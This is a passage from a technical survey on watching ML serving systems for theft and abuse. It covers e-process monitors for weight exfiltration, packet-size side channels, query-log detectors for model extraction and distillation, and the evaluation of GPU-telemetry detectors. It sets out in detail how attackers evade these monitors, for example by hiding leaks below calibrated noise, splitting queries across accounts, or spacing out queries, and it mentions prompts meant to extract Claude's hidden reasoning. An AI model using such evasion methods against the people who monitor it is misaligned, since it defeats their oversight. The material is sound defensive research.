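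Their method looks at whole answers and measures the margin wherever the replay differs from the answer. The margin is the gap between the two highest sums in the replay. Rounding often changes which sum is highest when the margin is tiny, but hardly ever when it is wide. The researchers set seven margin thresholds and check whether each answer contains a mismatch at or above each one.

First, the monitor needs an estimate of how often answers from an honest server exceed its thresholds. The team used 125 honest answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to count how many exceeded each one. That count could be low by luck, so the method uses a cautious upper limit, q, on the true rate. Even if none of the second 125 answers exceeds a threshold, q is 5.6%. Using this limit protects against false alarms but can hide a weak attack. More calibration answers would lower q.

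For each threshold, the evidence M starts at 1. After every answer, the monitor updates it:

new M = old M × [1 + λ(A − q)]

A is 1 if the answer contained a mismatch at or above that threshold and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers and is zero unless those answers suggest a rate above q. The monitor averages the seven values of M and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

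For example, take q = 0.2 and λ = 2.5. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies M by 3, and any other answer halves it. On an honest server where 20% of answers contain a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the expected value of M stays the same. If a thief raises the share to 60%, M grows by about 47% per answer on typical runs and passes 200 after roughly 14 answers.

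A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 coins. This result, known as Ville's inequality, makes the method "anytime-valid": the operator can check after every answer, for as long as the server runs, with at most a 0.5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The calibration may also produce a q that is too low, which raises this limit to 1%. By contrast, an ordinary test with a 1% false-positive rate, repeated on fresh data every day, would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

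The 1% limit applies to a single stream of answers, so an operator who runs a separate e-process for each of 1,000 servers should expect up to ten of them to raise a false alarm eventually.

The guarantee also requires that the model, hardware, serving software and mix of prompts stay the same as during calibration, and that the server was honest while the operator collected the calibration answers. A software update or a wave of unusual prompts could raise an honest server's mismatch rate above q, and the monitor would count the difference as evidence of theft. The experiments processed one request at a time, so they did not include varying batch sizes, which Rinberg and colleagues call the most common source of rounding noise.

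### Results against two kinds of thief

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers on four models. The seed-blind attacker doesn't know the random numbers used in sampling and hides data by choosing among tokens with similar logits. Since the random numbers may have strongly favoured one of these tokens, rounding can't easily explain many of the mismatches. The seed-aware attacker knows which token the replay will produce. It outputs the runner-up only when the two are nearly tied, which imitates ordinary rounding noise. It can leak more data by accepting wider gaps, but is then easier to detect.

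The table gives the share of attacked streams that raised an alarm within 250 answers. The figures in brackets are hidden bits per token.

| Model | Honest tokens that differed on replay | Seed-blind attack | Seed-aware, narrow gaps | Seed-aware, medium gaps | Seed-aware, wide gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 100% (0.105) | 0% (0.007) | 45.9% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 100% (0.183) | 5.6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
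| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 100% (0.159) | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 1.7% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 100% (0.120) | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The monitor detected the seed-blind attacker after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and no honest stream raised an alarm. However, each set of 1,000 streams came from repeatedly sampling the same pool of 250 answers. This shows that the order of the answers hardly matters, but it is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate recordings would be.

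The seed-aware attacker almost always escaped detection on the last two models, both mixture-of-experts models. Their honest answers contained more mismatches at wide margins, which raised q and gave the attacker more room to hide. The researchers caution that four models are too few to attribute this to the design. Monitoring for longer would not necessarily help, because evidence does not build up if the attacker stays below q.

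The team also tried an alarm that goes off at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' dangerous class. It missed every seed-blind attack, because the seed-blind attacker uses only the model's top choices, which fall in the suspicious class at worst. It also flagged at least 98% of honest streams, because rounding occasionally puts an honest token in the dangerous class. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues did not propose this alarm, and a rule that counted suspicious tokens might have done better.

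The undetected leaks would be a very slow way to steal a whole model. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to 1.15 bits each, takes up about 35 billion bits. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking it would take more than a trillion tokens, or about 4 billion answers of the length in the test. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 30 such answers. The attackers in the test also relied on the service to return the probabilities of the top tokens, so withholding these would force a thief to use a slower code.

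### Listening to encrypted answers

Someone on the network between the server and a customer can learn about a chatbot's answer without breaking into either computer. Encryption hides the text but usually leaves the size and timing of each packet visible. Many chatbots send each token as soon as it is ready, often in its own packet, so packet size can reveal token length. If the encryption and formatting always add 90 bytes, packets of 92, 93 and 96 bytes contain tokens of 2, 3 and 6 characters. The tokens " I", " am" and " sorry" would fit, counting the leading spaces.

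Many other phrases fit too, but a language model trained on typical chatbot answers can rank the possibilities. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used this method to reconstruct parts of commercial chatbots' answers. Microsoft researchers used packet sizes and timing in 2025 to identify the topics of encrypted conversations.

The server cannot detect the listener, just as it cannot detect a probe on its power cable. It receives no extra requests and sends the same packets as before.

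The provider can only make the packets less informative, by padding them all to the same size, putting several tokens in each, or sending them at a steady pace. Rinberg and colleagues recommend padding and steady timing as part of a wider defence against leaks. Grouping tokens makes the text appear in bursts. Padding 4-byte tokens to 32 bytes, for example, multiplies the text traffic by eight, and the provider would have to raise its egress limit to match.

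If the model server adds the padding, a weight thief can hide stolen data in it, because the replay checks only the tokens. A separate gateway should therefore add the padding. The replay would also miss a compromised server signaling bits to an accomplice by delaying packets, but the gateway can prevent this by sending packets at a steady pace.

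## Query logs and the copying or probing of a model

An attacker can extract a model by sending requests through its public API, without breaking into the system, and each request can look harmless. The hardware detectors for adversarial inputs check one input at a time, but recognising model extraction requires comparing many requests, which the query log makes possible.

### Why these attacks take many queries

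Model extraction often starts with a small set of realistic inputs. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes how the attacker sends these to the target model and trains a substitute on the outputs. The attacker then uses the substitute to create new inputs, for example by shifting each picture a fixed step with FGSM, and queries the target for their labels. In one well-known version, the number of created pictures doubles every round.

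The search for an adversarial example also takes many queries if the attacker sees only the model's answers. Methods such as FGSM need the model's gradient, so the attacker has to estimate it. One way is to take a picture near the boundary between two answers and add small random changes u₁ to uₙ, one at a time. Each change gets a score s of +1 if it produces the wrong answer the attacker wants, and −1 if it doesn't. The average

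(s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ) / n

points roughly towards the wrong answer. The attacker moves the picture a little in that direction and repeats the process, which fills the log with near-copies of one picture.

Some privacy attacks use the same search. An attacker can test whether a model was trained on a certain picture (membership inference) by measuring how much the picture must be changed to alter the model's answer, because answers tend to be more stable on training pictures than on new ones. A version that needs fewer queries sends a few rotated or shifted copies and checks which keep their label. Model inversion tries to reconstruct training data, such as the face of someone a recognition model can identify, by repeatedly adjusting an artificial picture. According to Ko, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *PrivMon*, the boundary search typically takes 4,000 to 5,000 queries and the reconstruction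 about 55,000.

### Distances between queries in PRADA

Juuti and colleagues present PRADA as the first generic method for detecting extraction. It relies on the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, roughly follows a bell curve. The researchers expected the distances between an ordinary customer's pictures to do the same. An attacker who shifts pictures by a fixed step keeps producing the same few distances, which show up as spikes in the distribution.

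For each new picture, PRADA finds the closest earlier picture from the same customer that received the same label, and records the distance between the two. (To save time, it compares new pictures only with a selection of earlier ones that lie reasonably far apart.) Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are over three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic for the rest:

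W = (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₁ to dₙ are the distances in order of size, d̄ is their mean, and the constants a₁ to aₙ reflect how values from a bell curve are usually spaced. W is close to 1 if the distances fit a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ that the defender chooses.

The table shows how many queries each of three attacks had sent when the alarm went off. To measure false alarms, the team split harmless customers' queries into chunks of 50 and counted the chunks with at least one alarm.

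| Model | δ | Harmless chunks flagged | Random pictures, then a search for boundaries | Small fixed steps | Larger steps in several directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, without picture sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

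A rate of 0.6% per chunk adds up for customers who send many pictures. If each customer sends 6,000 pictures, which fill 120 chunks, PRADA would flag an average of 0.7 chunks per customer.

The 0.1% figure excludes one test, in which a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer. These sequences caused many false alarms at that threshold. Successive pictures of one sign are much more alike than pictures of different signs, so the distances between pictures do not follow a bell curve even though the customer is harmless.

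Most of the alarms came soon after the attacker switched from realistic pictures to artificial ones. KnockoffNets, a later attack, copies a model using natural pictures from other collections, so it never makes that switch. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to this attack.

An attacker can also send dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this would take at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as the attack itself uses, and their attempts to create suitable pictures from random noise failed. Opening more accounts is easier. One attack on the digit model used 1,600 queries. If 16 accounts sent 100 each, none would produce the 101 distances PRADA needs, so the test would never run.

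### Near-copies in a stream of queries

Detectors for adversarial search keep a history of queries and look for near-copies. Ko and colleagues discuss two, Stateful Detection and Blacklight. Stateful Detection turns each picture into a list of features and finds its nearest neighbours among all previous queries. The search slows as the history grows, and the defender needs the target's training data to build the feature extractor. Blacklight compares samples of pixels instead, which is faster, but it has no method for deleting old queries.

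PrivMon applies the same idea to privacy attacks. It passes each picture through AlexNet, an older image classifier, and uses the internal activations φ(x) as features. These change less than the pixels do when somebody rotates or shifts a picture. PrivMon then reduces the features to a code of 2,048 bits. Each bit depends on a random direction r:

bit = 1 if r · φ(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Similar pictures usually get similar codes, so PrivMon can find likely neighbours without measuring the distance to every earlier query. It keeps the latest 5,000 queries, averages the distances from a new query to its two nearest neighbours, and flags the query if the average is below a fixed threshold. The operator can then refuse to answer or return a random label.

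In the main tests, PrivMon detected attacks after their first two queries. The table shows how well some of the attacks worked with and without it. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time in the membership attacks and almost never in the face reconstruction.

| Attack | Pictures | Success without PrivMon | Success with PrivMon | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, boundary search | CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
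| Membership, rotated copies | CIFAR-100 | 93.8% | 57.3% | 3.8% |
| Membership, shifted copies | CIFAR-100 | 91.6% | 73.9% | 4.5% |
| Face reconstruction | CelebA | 89.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |

Blacklight did almost as well as PrivMon against the boundary search, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.985. This membership attack uses the same algorithm as a search for adversarial examples, which Blacklight was designed to detect. Against rotated or shifted copies, Blacklight's ROC-AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, close to guessing, because even a small rotation changes most of the pixels.

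PrivMon keeps only the last 5,000 queries in memory, and at a million queries a day, that many pass in about seven minutes. The rotation attack needs only 11 copies of a picture, so an attacker who sends one every seven minutes or so could test a person's record in about 80 minutes without two copies being in PrivMon's memory at the same time.

Ko and colleagues tested an attacker who worked on 2,500 pictures at once so that copies of any one picture were far apart. PrivMon missed 90 to 98% of the malicious queries. With a memory of 100,000 queries, it missed 9 to 30% but flagged 5 to 10% of harmless queries. The researchers calculate that evading this larger memory would take 1,196 days, assuming the attacker sends only one query in each stretch of 100,000. But an attacker who sent one query per picture in each stretch would need 11 stretches, or about half a day at the query rate in their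 calculation.

Another attacker knew how PrivMon measured similarity and altered each query to look different from the others. PrivMon flagged none of the malicious queries. The changes made the boundary search less accurate, but it still succeeded 81% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with 97% without a detector. A detector that refuses queries can help such an attacker, who can keep increasing the differences until the refusals stop.

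### One attack spread over many accounts

PrivMon compares each query with recent queries from all customers, so using several accounts would not hide an attack from it. A detector that examines one account at a time is much easier to evade.

Suppose a language model provider handles 10 million requests a day and reviews any account that sends more than 500 requests, or more than 50 variations of the same prompt. An attacker wants 20,000 answers to variations of one prompt. To hide the variations, the attacker opens 1,000 accounts and sends 20 variations and 20 unrelated requests from each. The accounts share 50 payment cards.

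| How the provider groups requests | Variations in each group | Over the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| By account | 20 | No |
| By payment card | 400 | Yes |
| By similar prompts, across all accounts | 20,000 | Yes |

Each account also stays far below the limit of 500 requests. The attack therefore no longer shows up in the per-account figures, although the provider still answers all 20,000 variations.

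Payment methods are one of several signals that accounts belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also lists IP addresses, request metadata, coordinated timing and repeated prompts. An attacker can disguise most of these signals with virtual cards, disposable email addresses, and proxies that route traffic through home internet connections. Repeated prompts may be harder to disguise, because an attacker who wants to copy a particular skill has to keep asking for it.

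The software that distributes an attacker's requests across accounts may also leave a pattern. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines this software and cites new-api, a gateway that can use its accounts' keys in strict rotation. If 1,000 requests rotate through ten accounts, each account sends exactly 100, whereas random assignment would typically produce counts that differ from 100 by about ten. Unusually even counts could therefore be a clue, though an honest company may use the same software to share work among its own accounts.

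### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

For language models, people usually call this kind of copying distillation. Companies also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In a February report, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cites |
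|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If many accounts switch models together, that could help a provider link them, although ordinary customers also rush to try new releases.

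Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In another case, an unnamed company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its hidden reasoning, and then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

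The published totals roughly indicate how busy each account was. The first row of the table comes from an Anthropic letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare describes, and the others come from the September report.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
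| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot AI, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

An account that averages 860 exchanges a day sends one about every 100 seconds around the clock. That would look unusual for a person but not for a company's software. Six or 26 a day would look normal for almost anyone. Some accounts probably sent much more than others, and Anthropic banned many along the way, so individual accounts may have differed greatly from these averages.

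Other organisations have made similar accusations. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that Chinese companies were using third-party routers and networks of unauthorised resellers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

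DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* and Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared. The Chinese embassy called a similar claim in a White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Computer Weekly notes that the American companies also face accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

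Anthropic's reports describe the evidence but do not include the logs, so outsiders cannot check which company was behind each account. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported. A provider can more easily count the accounts than identify who ultimately received the answers, particularly when a reseller is involved.

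### Detecting coordinated requests to language models

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, an October 2026 preprint, compares monitoring accounts separately with monitoring them together. In the tests, the attacker's prompts resembled a training dataset, and each account sent about as many requests as an ordinary one. Monitoring accounts separately caught essentially none of the campaigns, while pooling them caught the campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. If that 2% also refers to weeks, that would be about one false alarm a year.

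The pooled result is more convincing because the researchers tested the pooled monitor on new data, whereas they tested the per-account monitors on the weeks they had used for development. But the pooled monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, whatever the reason. The preprint gives the example of a customer who uses ten accounts to benchmark a model and looks just like a distiller to the monitor.

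*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses a related approach that can work on one account, a group of accounts or all traffic. It converts requests into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares a batch of recent requests with a collection of ordinary ones. If ρ is the share of attack requests, the batch is a mixture:

batch = (1 − ρ) × ordinary requests + ρ × attack requests

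The choice of batch affects how easy the attack is to detect. In the earlier example, ρ is 0.5 for each account, but each account has only 40 requests, and an ordinary customer might also spend a day on one subject. The whole service has many more requests, but ρ is only 0.002. Grouping accounts by payment card gives batches of 800 requests with ρ still at 0.5. Metadata and content therefore work better together than either does alone.

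QUEEN, a 2025 defence, measures how sensitive each customer's queries are and alters the model's output scores once that sensitivity passes a threshold. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that an attacker can evade such defences by splitting the queries across many accounts.

All these methods work only if the attacker's requests differ from ordinary ones, and sometimes they don't. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. These were ordinary questions from real people, so the content of a single request would not reveal the attack. As a group, the requests might still differ from those of Claude's usual customers, for example in language or subject. Investigators may also find the relay through its accounts and network addresses.

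Training on bought transcripts is even harder to detect. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on conversations that resellers had saved and sold. The requests came from people who wanted to use Claude, and SenseTime did not have to send any itself. The resellers' accounts may look suspicious, but the query log does not record what happened to the answers afterwards.

### Heavy users and false alarms

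The three US agencies recommend looking for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscription price, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A small software firm that runs coding agents all day from the moment it subscribes would also look suspicious by these criteria, as would researchers who test a model on thousands of questions. *DistillGuard* (2026) argues that a distillation query is indistinguishable from a legitimate one from the API's side.

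The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. Anthropic can require suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those that fail. A genuine customer can usually resolve this, but loses some time and privacy. A ban based on shared payment details or addresses could do more harm, since one mistake could cut off every employee of a company or every customer of a legitimate reseller.

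The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing why, and has no reason to complain to the provider. The benefit is also uncertain. *DistillGuard* tested nine configurations of defences that change the model's output, and most gave limited protection even against the simplest attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether such a defence counts as effective depends on how many queries and how much other data the attacker has, and how they use the API.

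### The privacy cost of query logs

A log detailed enough to reveal distillation also contains whatever customers wrote. In the relayed requests, Anthropic found names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords. Most of the users thought they were using a Chinese company's model, so they had not agreed to Anthropic's terms and probably did not know that it had their data. One user had uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, all of a single person who used neither service.

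These discoveries required reading some of the content, and they helped Anthropic show that the requests came from other companies' customers. A provider that deleted all requests immediately would protect those customers better but would have trouble recognising a relay.

Storing less detail can reduce the problem. PRADA keeps about half of an ordinary customer's pictures, roughly 28 MB for 6,000 traffic-sign images. A detector could instead store only similarity codes like PrivMon's, which are much harder to read than the originals. The codes are not anonymous, though, because someone who already has a particular photograph could calculate its code and check whether a customer had sent a similar one.

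The provider also has to decide how long to keep query records. In PrivMon's tests with spaced-out queries, the longer memory caught many attacks that the shorter one missed, but the provider had to store 20 times as many queries. Detecting campaigns that last for months requires even longer records.

The US agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, because an attacker may spread a campaign across several of them. Exchanging the addresses and payment details of suspicious accounts would reveal much less than exchanging prompts, but it could still cause a wrongly suspected customer to lose access to several services at once.

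## Turning recorded measurements into a trained detector

Most detectors that rely on hardware readings or system calls learn from recorded measurements. Researchers log these measurements while a model runs normally and, often, while it is under attack. They turn the log into labelled examples, train a classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A mistake in any of these steps can make the detector's measured accuracy higher than it will be on a live server.

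*Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring* (Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2021) describes each step in detail. Zoppi and Ceccarelli tried to recognise adversarial images from GPU readings provided by NVIDIA's own software, and they have published their recordings. Their image classifiers are small by today's standards, but building a detector still involves the same problems.

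### Recording without giving the answer away

The team trained 12 classifiers, four on handwritten digits (MNIST) and eight on two sets of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). They altered the test images with 14 attacks and added all-black and all-white images as extreme cases. Each classifier then processed ordinary and altered images on one Quadro RTX 5000 GPU while a program logged the GPU's readings.

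The GPU warmed from about 30 °C to over 60 °C as it worked. If the team had run all the ordinary images first and all the altered ones afterwards, a detector could have scored well from the temperature alone. They therefore alternated between 15 seconds of ordinary images and 15 seconds of one attack, pausing for about two seconds between them. They discarded the first and last 50 of the roughly 500 rows in each slot because starting and stopping also affects the readings. After 25 to 30 repetitions of the whole cycle, they had about 800,000 rows for each classifier, half of them from ordinary images.

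Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, show what can happen without such precautions. They examined a public dataset of network traffic whose creators had recorded each type of attack in a separate period. When they added the raw timestamps to the other features, one classifier's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for attacks and harmless traffic) rose from 92.58% to 99.28%. The classifier had partly learned when the attacks took place, which would not help it recognise later attacks.

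Careful analysis afterwards cannot fully repair such recordings. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) points out that if each class is recorded in its own session, a classifier can learn to recognise the session, even if all the training data were recorded before the test data. Benda and colleagues' six GPU recordings have this weakness.

### From readings to examples

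Zoppi and Ceccarelli could read 104 indicators from NVIDIA's software through five types of query. The main query returned new values about every 30 milliseconds, but two others took about a second and returned hundreds of lines each time. To each row from the main query, the team added the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the latest results from the two slower queries. They dropped the timestamps, two queries that returned mostly empty values, and every indicator that never changed. This left 12 indicators, and each row of 12 values became one example.

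Combining separate instruments also requires aligning their clocks. Rahman and Tajdari checked NVML's power readings against a smart plug and found a median time difference of 78 milliseconds. A difference that small hardly matters with one reading a second, but it would span more than two of Zoppi and Ceccarelli's rows. In *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN*, Fard, Komarov and Wunder (2026) combined radio measurements and network records from a mobile network by counting time from the start of each recording. They kept periods with missing radio data and used the share of missing seconds as a feature. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) similarly treats gaps in monitoring data as a possible warning that a GPU is about to fail.

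A single row shows the GPU's state but not how it is changing. Rahman and Tajdari therefore cut their recordings into 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each:

- Thirteen statistics, such as the mean, the range and several percentiles, for each of the nine NVML signals, which makes 117 features.
- Fifteen autocorrelations, which measure how closely load, power and memory use resemble their own values from 1 to 20 seconds earlier.
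- Thirty-four others, including the ratio of power to load, the slope of memory use and the strength of regular cycles in power.

For a signal x with mean x̄, the autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds is

r(k) = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

A training run that repeats the same step every ten seconds will have a high r(10), even if its average power matches another program's. With averages alone, the classifier would often make mistakes. On one GPU model, 101 of 286 settings for non-training programs had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

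### What the labels mean

Labelling was easy for Zoppi and Ceccarelli because each slot contained only ordinary or only altered images. Real traffic is mixed, so a window may contain both. Fard and colleagues label a window as an attack if at least half of its network connections belong to one. This rule labels a brief attack in a busy window as harmless, so the classifier learns to ignore similar attacks.

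Researchers also have to decide whether to count failed attacks as attacks. Zoppi and Ceccarelli made one set from all the altered images and another from only those that had fooled the classifier. They copied the images in the second set until it was large enough. The detector did about equally well on both sets. They conclude that altered images change the GPU's activity whether or not the attack succeeds.

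It is less certain that the detector recognises attacks specifically. It was usually very accurate on the black and white pictures, which are unusual but harmless. The team did not test ordinary images with random noise as strong as the attacks, so the detector may only be reacting to noise.

### Shuffled rows

With all the attacks and the black and white pictures combined, detection accuracy was above 0.7 on all four digit classifiers and reached 0.81 on one. It was 0.67 and 0.65 on two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Single attacks were easier to detect, and accuracy was above 0.9 for several of them. Each reading alone carried little information about the label, though power draw carried the most.

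For these tests, the team shuffled the rows and used 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for the final test. Shuffling means that rows the GPU produced almost at the same moment can land in different sets. Each row next to a test row has a 50% chance of being in the training set, so about 94% of test rows have at least one training row among their four nearest neighbours (two on each side), within 60 milliseconds. That training row nearly always comes from the same slot and so has the same label.

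A detector could therefore gain accuracy by recognising conditions specific to a slot, such as an unusual combination of slowly changing readings. The alternating schedule stops a simple temperature rule from working, but it does not prevent this. The effect was probably limited here, because a detector that reliably recognised slots would have scored much higher than 0.65. Keeping all the rows from a slot together in either the training or the test data would give a fairer result, and holding out whole repetitions of the cycle for testing would be even better.

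In another dataset, Roy and Minu found that random splitting raised the share of attacks detected by up to 14 percentage points, compared with keeping each recording session together. In Fard and colleagues' data, a random split would have put parts of 41 of the 42 recordings in both the training and test sets. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, describes random splits of closely related records as a recurring weakness.

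Overlapping windows can leak data between the training and test sets even when researchers split by time. *ST-GAT* (2026) notes that if windows contain T records and start s records apart, neighbouring windows share T − s records. Rahman and Tajdari keep all the windows from a run on the same side of the split because their neighbouring windows share half of their readings. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) splits the data before cutting the windows. Scaling and feature selection should also use only the training data, because a scale calculated from all the data contains information about the test set.

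Large row counts can also make a result look more precise than it is. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) notes that windows with 75% overlap give about four times as many test rows as non-overlapping windows, but not four times as many independent tests. The uncertainty in Zoppi and Ceccarelli's figure of 0.81 would be about 0.2 percentage points if all their test rows were independent, and about two points if the rows within each slot were perfectly correlated.

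### Equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases

Zoppi and Ceccarelli also balanced their data, so half of the test rows came from attacks. This makes accuracy easy to interpret, because a detector that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. But accuracy on balanced data does not show how many false alarms the detector would raise in use.

If the detector with an accuracy of 0.81 is equally accurate on attack and ordinary rows, it would flag 19% of ordinary rows, or about six a second. If one row in a thousand came from an attack, only about one alarm in 235 would be real.

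Balancing the training data also affects the detector's scores. If a classifier trained on equal numbers gives a row a 90% probability of being an attack, the operator has to adjust this for the true share of attacks, π:

real odds = (p / (1 − p)) × (π / (1 − π))

If a detector trained on balanced data gives an attack probability of p = 0.9, but the actual attack rate is π = 0.001, correcting for that rate lowers the odds from 9 to about 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%. Balanced data are still useful for training when attacks are rare, as long as researchers report the true-positive and false-positive rates separately.

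Detection was also easier in the experiment than in real use because every image in an attack slot was altered. The GPU can process many of these small images in 30 milliseconds, so each reading describes a group of them. Zoppi and Ceccarelli acknowledge that their method could not find a few altered images scattered among ordinary ones. They suggest it could still help when a camera films an altered road sign over many successive frames.

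### Holding out a run, a machine, a model or an attack

Rahman and Tajdari put their classifier through more demanding tests. It is meant to detect secret model training on GPUs, which a regulator might forbid or require companies to report. This differs from detecting an attack on a model, but in both cases people may try to evade detection. About half of the 867 training runs were disguised as something else.

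The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. The table shows its accuracy when the researchers left different things out of its training data.

| Left out of training | Accuracy on what was left out | What the classifier still knew |
|---|---|---|
| Individual runs | 98.2% | Other runs of the same programs |
| One ordinary program at a time | 97.6% on average | Other programs of the same general kind |
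| One GPU model at a time, ordinary programs only | 100% on eight models, over 99% on the ninth | The same kinds of program on other GPUs |
| One family of disguises at a time, 20 families | 92.2% on average, from 42.6 to 100% | The other families |

The results for unseen GPUs depended on training data from eight other GPU models. When the researchers trained on data from a single consumer GPU and tested on data-centre GPUs, accuracy often fell below 50%.

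The test with disguises is the most informative about future evasion. When the training data included a family, the classifier detected all of that family's runs. When the training data left a family out, the classifier detected less than 90% of the runs for five of the 20 families. Two of those five came from evaders who could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier detected an average of 87.4% of the runs from one of these two families and 42.6% from the other, the lowest figure for any family.

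Even this test somewhat favors the classifier, because the researchers designed some of the 166 features after studying the same disguises they then left out of the training data. A stronger test would use disguises that a separate team created after the features were final. The tests also covered at most eight GPUs at a time and no servers that answer many users at once.

Zoppi and Ceccarelli trained a separate detector for each of the 12 classifiers, always with examples of the attacks it had to recognise. Their figures therefore don't show whether a detector would work on a new model or against a new attack.

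Research outside security gives some idea of how much such a change can reduce accuracy. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, studied phones that estimate their position in a mine from the local magnetic field. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance measured with a random split was 0.14 higher than on unseen phones and 0.41 higher than on unseen people. These figures do not apply to GPUs, but machines and their users also vary in data centres.

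### Supervised, one-class and sequential detectors

The choice of detector depends partly on what the researchers were able to record.

| Type | Data it needs | How it handles a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled recordings of attacks and harmless use | Detects it if it resembles a known attack |
| One-class | Harmless recordings that cover the full range of normal use | Detects it if it moves the readings outside that range, but also flags new harmless activity |
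| Sequential | Readings in order, and an estimate of how they normally vary | Can detect a small change that lasts, but may miss a brief one |

Zoppi and Ceccarelli chose a supervised detector because earlier studies had found this type more accurate. They tried about ten algorithms and settled on a neural network that first converts categories into lists of numbers.

A one-class detector can be trained without collecting attacks. *Anomaly Detection using Autoencoders in High Performance Computing Systems* (2018) trained a network to reconstruct readings from healthy supercomputers and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of a fault. The detector was 88 to 96% accurate and found types of fault that were not in its training data. But anything unfamiliar can trigger an alarm. DynaHug, for example, flagged every model in a collection unlike its training data.

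Counting false alarms requires harmless recordings that were not used to build the detector, so Almusaddar and colleagues kept three sets of 100 GPU recordings, two harmless and one of attacks. They took their references from one harmless set, counted false alarms on the other and measured detection on the attack set.

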